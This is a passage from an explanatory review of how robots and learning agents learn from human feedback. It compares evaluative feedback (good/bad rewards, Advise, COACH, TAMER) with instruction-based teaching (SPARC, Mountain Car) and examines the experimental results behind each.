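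The robot also learns from its ordinary reward, so the program has two estimates for each action. Advise multiplies them and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose that, from experience alone, the robot gives rolling straight in a 30% chance of being best, swinging in 50%, and rolling back 20%. Multiplying by the label weights of 64, 4 and 1 gives 19.2, 2 and 0.2, which rescale to 90%, 9% and 1%. When the teacher is less reliable, the program relies more on the robot's own experience. If C is 0.55, the same labels give 40%, 45% and 15%, so swinging in still rates slightly higher than rolling straight in.

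Multiplying the opinions is correct if their errors are independent, but it requires a probability for each action, which an ordinary table of action values doesn't contain. Griffith and colleagues therefore used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for every action. To estimate the probabilities, the program repeatedly draws a random value from each range and counts how often each action has the highest value.

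### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the learner had to eat two pellets on a five-by-five grid without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The teacher was a program that knew the right action in every state and labelled the learner's moves "right" or "wrong". They varied how often the teacher gave a label (L) and how often the label was correct (C).

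They compared Advise with reward shaping and two other methods that also turn each label into a number. Action Biasing adds the number to an action's value only when the learner is choosing what to do, so it never affects the values of earlier actions. Control Sharing sometimes picks the action with the most praise and otherwise lets Q-learning choose.

All four methods used the same kind of "right"/"wrong" labels, so Najar and Chetouani correctly describe this as a study of evaluation. Bignold and colleagues mistook it for a study of instruction.

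The scores below compare the reward collected over 300 games with that of the same learner without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Negative scores mean the labels made learning worse. Each cell gives Pac-Man first, then Frogger.

| | Every move labelled, all correct | Every move labelled, 55% correct | One move in ten labelled, all correct | Half of moves labelled, 80% correct |
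|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

In what looks like a printing error, the published version of this table lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency" and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The headings are almost certainly right and the values swapped, because the paper's text attributes the −2.87 to reduced consistency and gives L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 for that case. The scores also fit, since a label that is right 55% of the time carries less than 0.01 bit of information and Advise gained practically nothing in the "Reduced Consistency" column.

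Advise clearly performed best when the labels were frequent and correct, and it never did noticeably worse than the learner without a teacher. But in Pac-Man, when the teacher labelled half the moves and got 80% of them right, Action Biasing scored 0.25 and Advise scored 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing gives labels too much influence, and that in this case the influence pushed the learner towards the goal without causing loops. In Frogger, reward shaping caused loops unless each label was worth a single point, so the researchers had to use that setting.

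Advise had one advantage in the comparison, because it received the true value of C while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect labels. Some of their bad scores could come from poor tuning. The researchers reply that needing this tuning is a weakness of those methods, because the right settings depend on the game as well as the teacher. When they enlarged Frogger to more than 33,000 states and kept the same settings, Advise still helped and the other three methods made almost no difference.

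Advise also tolerated some error in its estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the labels, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. An estimate of 1.0 is risky in general, because a program that treats every label as correct can settle on a wrong action after one mistaken label, especially when labels are rare.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. Advise does turn labels into numbers, but each count applies only to the action that was labeled. Advise never adds the counts up over future moves, so the robot can't build up value by repeating a loop of praised actions.

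Advise keeps a separate count for every state, which is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera and never gets exactly the same image twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled situations to similar ones. They still treated each label as unreliable evidence about whether the action was right. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

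### Human teachers, and what their silence means

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the Advise formula with 26 volunteers and an assumed C of 0.7. The volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games using those labels. On the harder of two boards, its average score was 354 without a teacher, 372 with labels from a simulated teacher, and 413 with labels from people. On the other board, the scores were 426, 444 and 462.

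The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted several good moves, while it marked all but one way of winning as wrong. This is encouraging for evaluation, but the volunteers watched fixed videos, so they never saw a learner improve or fail to respond to their feedback.

The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues found that the learner did best when it treated silence as "good", even with volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The researchers warn that the videos may explain this. The moves in them were better than random, so a learner that treated unlabelled moves as "good" was copying fairly good play. Labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad".

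Silence can also mean disapproval. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase off rats approaching from different sides of the screen. After each move, people could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In the first two studies, which recruited dog trainers, the teacher usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. In another 93, the teacher usually responded to both. The teacher usually punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones in only six sessions, and seldom responded at all in the other three.

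In a third study with people recruited online, teachers responded to both correct and wrong moves in 86% of the sessions counted. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made little difference. The best way to interpret a teacher's silence therefore depends more on the teacher than on the learner's appearance. Teachers can also change how they respond partway through a session. In the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with only rewards ended with both rewards and punishments.

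Loftin and colleagues' model gives silence a meaning that depends on the teacher. It has an error rate ε, a probability μ₊ that the teacher stays silent after a move they think is correct, and a probability μ₋ that they stay silent after one they think is wrong. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct move
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong move

If a teacher rewards 90% of apparently correct moves and punishes 10% of apparently wrong ones, then μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. At an error rate of 8.5%, the average in the first two studies, this teacher stays silent after 17% of correct moves and 83% of wrong ones, so silence is nearly as informative as a button press. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), learners that the same group built on this model learned faster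 than programs that treated feedback as numbers.

Teachers also differ in what they respond to. When Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by how they rated the dog's steps, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 seemed to rate the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Advise would treat that praise as evidence that walking away was right. More presses wouldn't correct this, because the teacher would praise the same step again. Some people also press "good" to encourage a move the robot hasn't made yet.

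### Judging a robot against its own past

TAMER and Advise both assume that a teacher's judgment of a move doesn't depend on what the robot did before it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by recruiting people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through the forbidden area, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route. People rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, a finer scale than two buttons.

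Everyone saw the same first step in the third round, but its average rating was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had always taken the slow route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. On average, people praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise. This agrees with comments from some of Hilpert and colleagues' participants.

COACH turns this habit into a formula called the advantage:

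A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the robot's current actions in state s. Suppose rolling straight in is worth 10, swinging in 6 and rolling back 2. If the robot always rolls back, swinging in has an advantage of 4 and deserves a "good". If it always rolls straight in, swinging in has an advantage of −4 and deserves a "bad". If it always swings in, the advantage is zero, so the teacher can stop pressing the buttons. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if feedback equals the advantage, COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

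The study's own data fit the formula only partly. For a dog that had always taken the slow route, another step along it has an advantage of zero, but people scored that step −18.3. They probably judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the task. An action menu largely avoids this problem because the teacher chooses a move instead of judging one.

MacGlashan and colleagues also ran COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions about 30 times a second. COACH, like TAMER, applies each button press to slightly earlier moves because the trainer takes time to react. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what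 it had learned.

The researchers set up a case to show why TAMER forgets. They first trained it to make the robot stay still near a ball, using a rapid burst of "good" presses that the program summed into one large reward. They then trained it to move the robot forward when a cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer pressed "good" once, it drove off. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying still, so the smaller reward from a single press lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any "good" press makes the action more likely.

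The trainer was a co-author who used the teaching strategies COACH was built for, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would learn from ordinary teachers. COACH also has no counterpart to Advise's C. A designer can reduce the effect of mistaken presses by lowering α, but that also slows learning from correct ones.

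## The kitchen experiments: rating a robot's actions or choosing them

TAMER, Advise and COACH all treat a button press as feedback on something the robot has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that many teachers would rather tell the robot what to do next. They gave 18 people a control for rewarding a simulated robot, and most used it at least sometimes to point at objects the robot should pick up. A later experiment in the same simulated kitchen let people choose the robot's actions and compared the results with those of a reward-based system.

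### Baking a cake in simulation

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which a robot called Sophie moves between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. The robot can move left or right to the next location, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put the bowl on the table, add the flour and eggs, mix them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven.

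The kitchen has more than 10,000 states, with between two and seven possible actions in each. Many actions ruin the attempt. If the robot puts the eggs or the spoon in the oven, for example, it receives a reward of −1 and starts again. The shortest route to a cake takes 28 actions, according to *SPARC*, a paper on the later experiment by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues. The robot earns +1 for a finished cake, but this reward is too distant to help much at the start, so the robot has to learn mostly from the teacher's rewards. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Thomaz and colleagues used, the +1 adds 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, to the value of the right first move.

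In the first experiment, people gave rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. The program treated these rewards like any others, because the researchers only wanted to see how people would use this option. The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

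People tried to direct the robot anyway. While it was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on it. The robot had done nothing useful with these objects yet, so the researchers concluded that people wanted it to use them next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. The interface may have encouraged this, since clicking on a tray is a natural way to ask for it. But in interviews many participants said they had meant to direct the robot, and many stopped using object rewards once they noticed that these made no difference.

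A reward meant as a suggestion can reinforce the wrong action. Suppose the teacher wants the robot to pick up the tray, and rewards the tray just after the robot has put down the spoon. The program credits the reward to putting down the spoon. None of the learning rules for "good" and "bad" covered so far would detect the mistake.

### Adding guidance and undo

Thomaz and her colleagues responded by giving people a separate control for suggestions, which Thomaz calls guidance. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), the teacher could right-click on an object before the robot acted, and the program would then try to choose an action involving that object. Guidance led to fewer failed attempts and an earlier first success, whether the teacher was an expert or an ordinary player.

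The robot also began to look back and forth between objects when it had several equally good options. This helped people decide when to step in. They gave more guidance when the robot had many options and less when it had few.

About 70% of the rewards in the first experiment were positive, and one possible reason was that people saw no reaction when they gave negative ones. Thomaz therefore also added an undo function. After a reward below −0.25, the robot lowers the value of its last action as usual and also reverses that action if it can. For example, if it has just picked up the flour, it puts the flour down.

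Thomaz tested this online with 97 people. The average number of failed attempts during training fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first successful cake fell from 209 to 165. Total actions in training fell by 12%, though this could be due to chance. With undo, a negative reward is still an evaluation, but it also determines the robot's next move. Undo can't fix every mistake, because the robot can't reverse an action like adding eggs to the bowl, and some mistakes end the attempt immediately.

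### How SPARC works

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt the kitchen and had people teach the robot in two ways. One was a reward system modelled on Thomaz and Breazeal's, with a reward slider, guidance, undo and a gaze that showed uncertainty. Teachers could guide the robot towards an object in front of it but not to another location, which is a serious limitation in a task where everything starts on the shelf and the robot carries one object at a time.

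The other system was SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. Before each action, the robot looks at the object or location it is about to use and waits two seconds. The teacher can click on any object or location to replace the planned action with another. If the teacher does nothing, the robot goes ahead. The kitchen therefore serves as an action menu that the teacher needs only for corrections. This saves the teacher effort and loses little information, because naming an action adds information only when the robot is wrong.

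SPARC has no reward button. An action that the teacher chooses earns 0.5, and one that the teacher lets pass earns 0.25. The action that the teacher replaced earns nothing, since the robot never carried it out. Both systems used this learning rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The update rule looks like Q-learning's, but it uses the highest value in the current state s instead of the next state s′. Value therefore never passes back from later states to earlier ones, and the robot learns only from what the teacher does in each state.

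For example, suppose the untrained robot is facing the shelf, with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9 as before. It looks at the spoon, but the teacher clicks on the bowl.

- The entry for picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The entry for the spoon stays at 0.
- The next time the robot is in this state, it looks at the bowl, because that entry is now the highest. The teacher does nothing.
- The entry rises by 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 − 0.125), or about 0.06, and reaches 0.18.

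One command is enough to change what the robot plans to do in that state, and each silent approval strengthens the new plan.

### Forty people try both

Senft and colleagues recruited 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning or robots. Half of them taught three robots with the reward system and then three with SPARC, and the other half did the reverse. Each robot started untrained. Participants could stop teaching whenever they liked, up to 25 minutes, and the robot then made one attempt on its own. It scored a point for each of six steps on the way to a finished cake.

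The table shows medians from people's first sessions, except for workload, which is an average from a questionnaire they filled in after their first three sessions. Higher workload scores mean people found the teaching more demanding. The expert figures are averages for one of the researchers, who taught five robots with each system using the best possible strategy.

| | New users, rewards | New users, SPARC | Expert, rewards | Expert, SPARC |
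|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Teaching time (minutes) | 16.3 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Teacher's inputs | 248 | 141 | – | – |
| Failed attempts in training | 9 | 3 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Workload | 12.9 | 8.95 | – | – |

Only five participants (12.5%) taught the whole task with the reward system. The paper reports 79 successful trials with SPARC, which would be about two thirds of the 120 sessions. SPARC scored higher whichever system people used first, and practice did not clearly improve scores with either system.

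People got faster with SPARC as they practiced. Those who started with it took a median of 9.0 minutes in their first session and 2.5 in their third. Those who used it after the reward system went from 4.0 minutes to 1.5. Teaching times with the reward system also fell, from 16.3 minutes to 6.2 for those who used it first. But scores with the reward system stayed low, so people probably gave up sooner, as Senft and colleagues suggest.

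The difference in workload was just as consistent. People who switched from rewards to SPARC rated SPARC's workload at 7.44, and those who switched from SPARC to rewards rated the reward system's workload at 13.9. The difference in the number of inputs was less reliable. SPARC needed fewer overall, but only two of the six sessions showed a clear difference when compared individually. New users were also far from using SPARC efficiently, since the median of 141 commands in the first session is about five times what one perfect run needs.

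### Why so few people succeeded with rewards

In the original experiment by Thomaz and colleagues, only one of the 18 people failed to teach the task, even though they had only rewards, without working guidance or undo. Oddly, a system with more functions did much worse about a decade later.

Senft and colleagues give two reasons. First, their participants knew less about machine learning than the earlier group. They rated themselves 1.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, while the earlier group rated itself 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, more than twice as far up its scale. Second, people did not reward correct actions consistently enough for the robot to learn.

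The second reason is convincing, but the learning rule made the problem worse. In ordinary Q-learning, a correct move that the teacher forgets to reward can still gain value if it leads to a state with a high value. The rule in this experiment doesn't allow that, so each of the 28 moves needs its own reward. If a teacher rewards each correct move with a probability of 90%, the chance of rewarding all 28 in one run is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. After two runs, the chance that every move has been rewarded at least once rises to 75%. SPARC avoids the problem because the program adds a reward after every action, even if the teacher forgets.

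Senft and colleagues say that ordinary Q-learning would have produced better robots, and that their results are a lower limit on performance. The results probably understate the reward system's performance much more than SPARC's. It's hard to say how much more, because passing value back also risks creating praise loops.

The way the robot chose its actions may also have had an effect. In this experiment it always took the action with the highest value. In Thomaz's undo experiment it chose at random, favouring actions with higher values, so it sometimes tried something else without being told. Senft and colleagues dropped the randomness because the 2008 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, which they were following, did not give the settings. They expected people's guidance to make up for it. But some robots under the reward system got stuck in cycles after repeated negative rewards, and people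 tended to keep trying the same remedy. With SPARC, always taking the highest-valued action is much less of a problem because the teacher can replace any action.

### What the comparison says about the two interfaces

People using the reward system had to choose the size of each reward with a slider and use a separate control for guidance. SPARC had a single control and fixed rewards. Some of the difference in workload could therefore come from the slider and the extra control, and two plain "good" and "bad" buttons might have been less tiring.

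However, guidance gave the reward system some of the benefits of an action menu, so a system with only "good" and "bad" might have done even worse. The experiment compares partial control plus rewards with full control, and the different features affect the result in opposite directions.

The two systems also treated silence differently. When the teacher did nothing, the robot received no reward from the teacher under the reward system, but 0.25 under SPARC. A designer could easily change the reward system to add 0.25 for every action the teacher doesn't punish. In the Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and others, learners did best when they treated silence as approval, so this change could have closed part of the gap. Repeating the kitchen experiment with only that change would show how much people gained from choosing actions and how much from not having to praise them.

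The clearest difference was in safety. Under the reward system, the robot ruined an average of 3.2 attempts even with an expert teacher who made no mistakes. With SPARC, the expert had no failures. The difference comes from the teaching method rather than the teacher's skill. Rewards arrive after the robot has acted, and partial guidance can't block every bad action, while SPARC lets the teacher step in beforehand.

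But a designer doesn't need a full action menu to get this benefit. Suppose the robot looks at the oven while holding the spoon, and the teacher has only a "bad" button. If the button cancels the planned action and makes the robot propose another, the spoon never reaches the oven. If only one of seven possible actions is right, the teacher would have to cancel three on average before it came up. This would be slower than clicking the right object, but it could be just as safe.

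But a teacher who judges a planned action must understand what the robot is planning before seeing the result. New users of SPARC still had a median of three failures in their first session, which fell to zero by their last session with SPARC. Senft and colleagues partly blame the interface for the early failures, because the robot's gaze showed which object it would use and people needed time to learn what that meant.

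### Could the robot simply replay the commands?

The expert taught the robot with SPARC in 36 seconds (0.6 minutes). If the robot had waited two seconds before each of the 28 actions, waiting alone would have taken 56 seconds, so the expert must have commanded many of the moves before the two seconds were up. At its fastest, teaching with SPARC is close to steering the robot through the task once.

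This raises an objection that Senft and colleagues discuss themselves. If the robot only has to repeat what the teacher told it to do, it could record the commands and play them back, without any learning algorithm. They reply that a table of values does several things that a recording can't:

- If the teacher sends the robot to the table and back for no reason, a recording repeats the detour. The table stores one preferred action per state, so the robot can leave it out.
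- The robot can pick up the task from any state it visited in training, and not only from the beginning.
- The teacher can leave the robot alone while it is doing well and correct it only when it plans something wrong.

The last point is the strongest, because people did use SPARC this way. Before starting the test, 37.5% of participants let the robot bake the whole cake without giving it any commands. But the test can't show whether the robot had learned more than a sequence. The kitchen is the same every time and nothing in it happens by chance, so replaying one successful run would also score six out of six. The researchers could have checked this by starting the test with the bowl already on the table, for example.

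Across the 79 successful trials, people taught the robot 47 different ways of baking the cake. This shows that SPARC can adapt to different teachers, although a recording would adapt just as well.

### When silence is a mistake

SPARC treats a teacher's silence as approval of whatever the robot does next, even if the teacher only looked away for two seconds. Senft and colleagues note that silence can also mean that the teacher reacted too slowly or did not want to step in, and SPARC counts these cases as approval too.

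An error takes more work to remove the longer it goes unnoticed. With the settings from the earlier example, one lapse gives a wrong action a value of 0.06. One command for the right action then gives that action a value of 0.14, so the robot changes its plan. One command is also enough after two lapses in the same state. After three, the wrong action has a value of 0.18 and one command raises the right action only to 0.17, so the teacher has to correct the robot twice.

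The teacher's lapses in different states can also combine into a loop. If the teacher lets the robot move left from one place and then right from the next, both moves gain value, and the robot may go back and forth until someone stops it. Unlike the praise loops under reward shaping, this loop comes from separate approvals of two moves that undo each other.

A designer could give the teacher more time, but that would delay every correct action. Some tasks don't allow even two seconds. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that can't wait for approval to brake for an obstacle, although braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. They suggest different approval rules for different types of action.

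The same paper describes a test of SPARC in which a teacher supervised a robot that helped children with an educational game. After 25 sessions and about an hour and a half of teaching, the robot chose a similar mix of actions on its own. The teacher reported making a few errors. She could press a button to delete those examples from the robot's training data, which corrected the policy but couldn't undo the effect on the child. The researchers had not planned for that effect, and later proposed letting the robot apologise. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, a field study of SPARC in child tutoring, also found that the robot could learn suitable behaviour from a limited number of demonstrations.

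Commands can mislead a robot even when the teacher is paying attention. *LEADOR* (2021) describes a study with children in which the teacher noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions. She used those actions more often towards the end of the training to make sure the robot learned them. Her commands therefore depended partly on the robot's habits, not only on the situation, much as praise does when people judge a robot against its past behaviour.

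### How much control teachers want

Of the 40 participants in the kitchen experiment, 38 preferred SPARC. Half of the 40 explained their preference with words such as "control", "command" or "what I want", although the question did not use these words. Several said they were frustrated by having only partial control under the reward system.

Most people had failed with the reward system, so they may have liked the other one only because it worked. The experiment by Thomaz and colleagues is better evidence that teachers want to direct the robot, because nearly everyone in it succeeded with rewards and many still tried to use them as instructions.

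Not every teacher wants control, however. Ten of Senft and colleagues' participants found the reward system more natural, and one explained that "people learn from their mistakes faster". Hilpert and colleagues include leaving the robot to explore by itself among the strategies that teachers choose on purpose. SPARC does not support this. If a teacher stays silent to let the robot find out what happens when it uses the spoon on the tray, the program adds 0.25 for that action and the robot becomes more likely to repeat it.

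## The Mountain Car experiment: the same two keys used to judge or to instruct

The reward system in the kitchen had a slider, a guidance control and an undo function, while SPARC had a single control, so the controls could explain some of the difference between the two systems. In the experiment by Bignold and colleagues, every teacher had only two keys. Ten people used them to agree or disagree with the learner's last action, which amounts to pressing "good" or "bad". Ten others used them to choose "left" or "right". None of the 20 knew anything about machine learning.

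### The task and the two sets of keys

Mountain Car is a standard test for learning programs. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. It has to go up the left-hand hill first and use the momentum from rolling back down. The program's only inputs are the car's position and speed, and it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. It gets a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top.

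The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving and to switch direction when it stops. The researchers explained this to both groups beforehand, so the evaluators knew as much about the right action as the instructors did.

The car took one step at a time, and the teacher had 500 milliseconds per step to press a key or leave the car alone. To see what a press does, suppose every action value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.25. After one step to the right:

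- with no press, the value of accelerating right falls to −0.25
- after a "bad", it falls to −0.5
- after a "good", it stays at 0, because the teacher's +1 cancels the cost of the step

If the teacher presses "right" in the instruction group, the car accelerates right and that action's value falls to −0.25, just as it would without a teacher. The program doesn't record that the teacher recommended the action. The next time the car is in that state and gets no advice, it will probably try something else, because the untried actions still have a value of 0. SPARC, by contrast, added a reward of 0.5 for every action the teacher chose. An instruction in Mountain Car directly affects only the current action, and it helps later only if it brings the car to states with higher values.

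### What the two groups did

An instruction counted as accurate if it named the best action, and an evaluation did if it approved the best action or rejected any other. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect.

| | Evaluation | Instruction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate presses | 48% | 95% | 0.00000000002 |
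| Number of steps with a press | Less than half as many | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a press | 27% | 47% | 0.11 |
| Understanding of the task, before | Higher | Lower | 0.054 |
| Understanding of the task, after | About the same | About the same | 0.70 |
| How well the car followed advice | Lower | Higher | 0.115 |

The last three rows are people's own ratings. The instructors were also more confident that their advice was correct, and most people in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent.

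Bignold and colleagues treated a difference as significant if its p-value was at most 0.1146, rather than the usual 0.05, mainly because the groups were small, they said. The p-value for how well the car followed advice is also exactly 0.1146, so they seem to have chosen the limit to include that result. With six independent tests at this limit, at least one would come out "significant" about half the time even if the interfaces had identical effects. Only the differences in accuracy and the number of advised steps are significant at 0.05, and only the difference in accuracy remains significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

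The accuracy gap is too large to plausibly be chance, even with ten people per group. The other results are suggestive at best. The evaluators' better understanding beforehand may mean, as the researchers propose, that judging an action is easier to grasp than recommending one, but in groups this small, a few confident people could have produced the same difference.

It's also not surprising that the instructors felt the car listened to them, since it carried out every instruction immediately, whereas a "good" or "bad" only moved a stored number by 0.25. That feeling could still matter to a designer. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a study of tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings, lists compliance with advice and speed of response among the features that most affected teachers' satisfaction.

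### Evaluations no better than coin flips

An accuracy of 48% is slightly worse than choosing between the two keys by coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time. An evaluation this inaccurate carries almost no information, while an instruction that is right 95% of the time carries about 0.7 bit.

Every evaluator pressed "good" more often than "bad". The share of "good" presses averaged 66% and ranged from 57% to 100%. This habit makes feedback less accurate when the learner is mostly wrong. If the car chose correctly 45% of the time, someone who pressed "good" at random 66% of the time would also be accurate 48% of the time.

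Both groups had two keys, so the number of keys can't explain the gap. Differences in knowledge can't easily explain it either, because the researchers had told everyone how to drive the car.

### What happens when a press is late

Bignold and colleagues suggest that delay was the main cause, because a press may arrive after the car has moved on to its next step. Suppose the car rolls left, stops after step 4 and then rolls right. The teacher makes no mistakes, but every press arrives one step late.

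| Step | Best action | What the evaluated car did | Late instruction | Late evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | – | – |
| 2 | Left | Right | "Left": correct | "Bad": correct |
| 3 | Left | Left | "Left": correct | "Bad": wrong |
| 4 | Left | Left | "Left": correct | "Good": correct |
| 5 | Right | Left | "Left": wrong | "Good": wrong |
| 6 | Right | Right | "Right": correct | "Bad": wrong |
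| 7 | Right | Right | "Right": correct | "Good": correct |

Five of the six late instructions are still correct, because the best action changes only when the car turns round. Only three of the six late evaluations are correct, because an untrained car changes its action often and a judgment of one step is a poor guide to the next. At step 3, for example, the car does the right thing but receives the "bad" that the teacher meant for step 2.

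Late presses could explain an effect of this size. If the car chooses the best action with probability q on each step, independently of the previous step, a perfect verdict that lands on the wrong step is still correct with probability q² + (1 − q)². This probability is 56% if the car picks at random among three actions, and 50% if it is right half the time. Nearly every press would have to be late to bring accuracy down to about 50%, which is plausible with a window of 500 milliseconds. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) cites average human response times of between 540 and 1,094 milliseconds.

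The instructors' errors are also consistent with delay. They clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, as expected if people pressed late. The evaluators' errors had no clear pattern, which is consistent with delay but also with most other explanations. Each person pressed the keys so few times that any pattern would be hard to see.

Some of those other explanations are worth testing. An instructor can follow a simple rule and press the same key for a whole swing, while an evaluator has to compare every new action with the rule. The evaluator also has to notice which way the car accelerated, and can misjudge this because the car can roll right for a while as it accelerates left. Some evaluators may have praised progress up the hill instead of the action, much as some of Ho and colleagues' participants praised the dog for being on the path.

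The recorded presses could help separate these explanations. If delay is the main cause, matching each press to the step before it and rescoring it should make the evaluations much more accurate. If the evaluators were judging the wrong thing, rescoring should make little difference.

Late instructions are also unusually likely to still be correct in Mountain Car, because the best action seldom changes. In a building with many short corridors, where the best action changes every second step, half of all instructions that arrive one step late would be wrong. The size of the accuracy gap therefore depends as much on this task as on the two interfaces. Each person taught for only a single attempt at the task.

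### What the Pac-Man and Frogger simulations leave out

Bignold and colleagues argue that the share of steps with a key press is a fairer measure of engagement than the number of presses, because instructed learners finish sooner and so give the teacher fewer chances to press. As evidence that learners improve faster with instruction, they cite simulations by Griffith and colleagues, but those simulations used only "right" and "wrong" labels. The argument may still be right, and the accuracy result doesn't depend on it.

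Griffith and colleagues also left late button presses for future work. Their simulated teacher always labeled the action the learner had just taken, and errors came from random noise. In Pac-Man, Advise gained nothing from labels that were 55% correct, and the Mountain Car evaluations were less accurate than that. Advise would be little help if late presses caused it to attach labels to the wrong actions.

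### Crediting a press to earlier steps

A program can allow for the delay. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), 19 people taught TAMER to drive the same kind of car by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, more than three times as fast as in Bignold and colleagues' experiment, so nobody could respond to an action before the next one.

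Their program treats the delay as uncertain and divides each press among recent steps. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, the share for a step that began t₁ seconds ago and ended t₂ seconds ago is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₂ to t₁

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. Suppose the teacher presses "good" 0.1 seconds after the latest step began. The shares are then:

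- the latest step (0 to 0.1 seconds ago): 0%
- the step before it (0.1 to 0.25 seconds ago): 12.5%
- the next one back (0.25 to 0.4 seconds ago): 37.5%
- the one before that (0.4 to 0.55 seconds ago): 37.5%
- the oldest (0.55 to 0.7 seconds ago): 12.5%

TAMER compares the press with the average of its predictions for these steps, weighted by their shares. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to its share. A single press still credits some actions the teacher didn't mean. But those neighbouring actions vary from one press to the next, so the errors tend to average out, while the intended action keeps getting credit.

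With 500-millisecond steps, the same rule would have helped Bignold and colleagues' evaluators. If an evaluator presses "bad" 0.1 seconds into a new step, the rule credits the whole press to the previous step. At 0.4 seconds, it splits the credit equally between the two steps. A press made a full second after the action would still come too late, so the assumed range of delays has to suit the teacher and the task.

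Each of the 19 trainers taught three cars for 20 attempts each, and the first car counted as practice. On average, the taught cars did better over all 20 attempts than cars that learned alone with a well-tuned relative of Q-learning. The advantage was largest at the start, and after five attempts the version of that algorithm tuned for longer training had caught up. People can therefore teach Mountain Car with only "good" and "bad", even at a much faster pace. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the presses, because TAMER also learns differently and generalises between similar states, and its trainers had more practice than Bignold and colleagues' participants.

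### Making each action last longer

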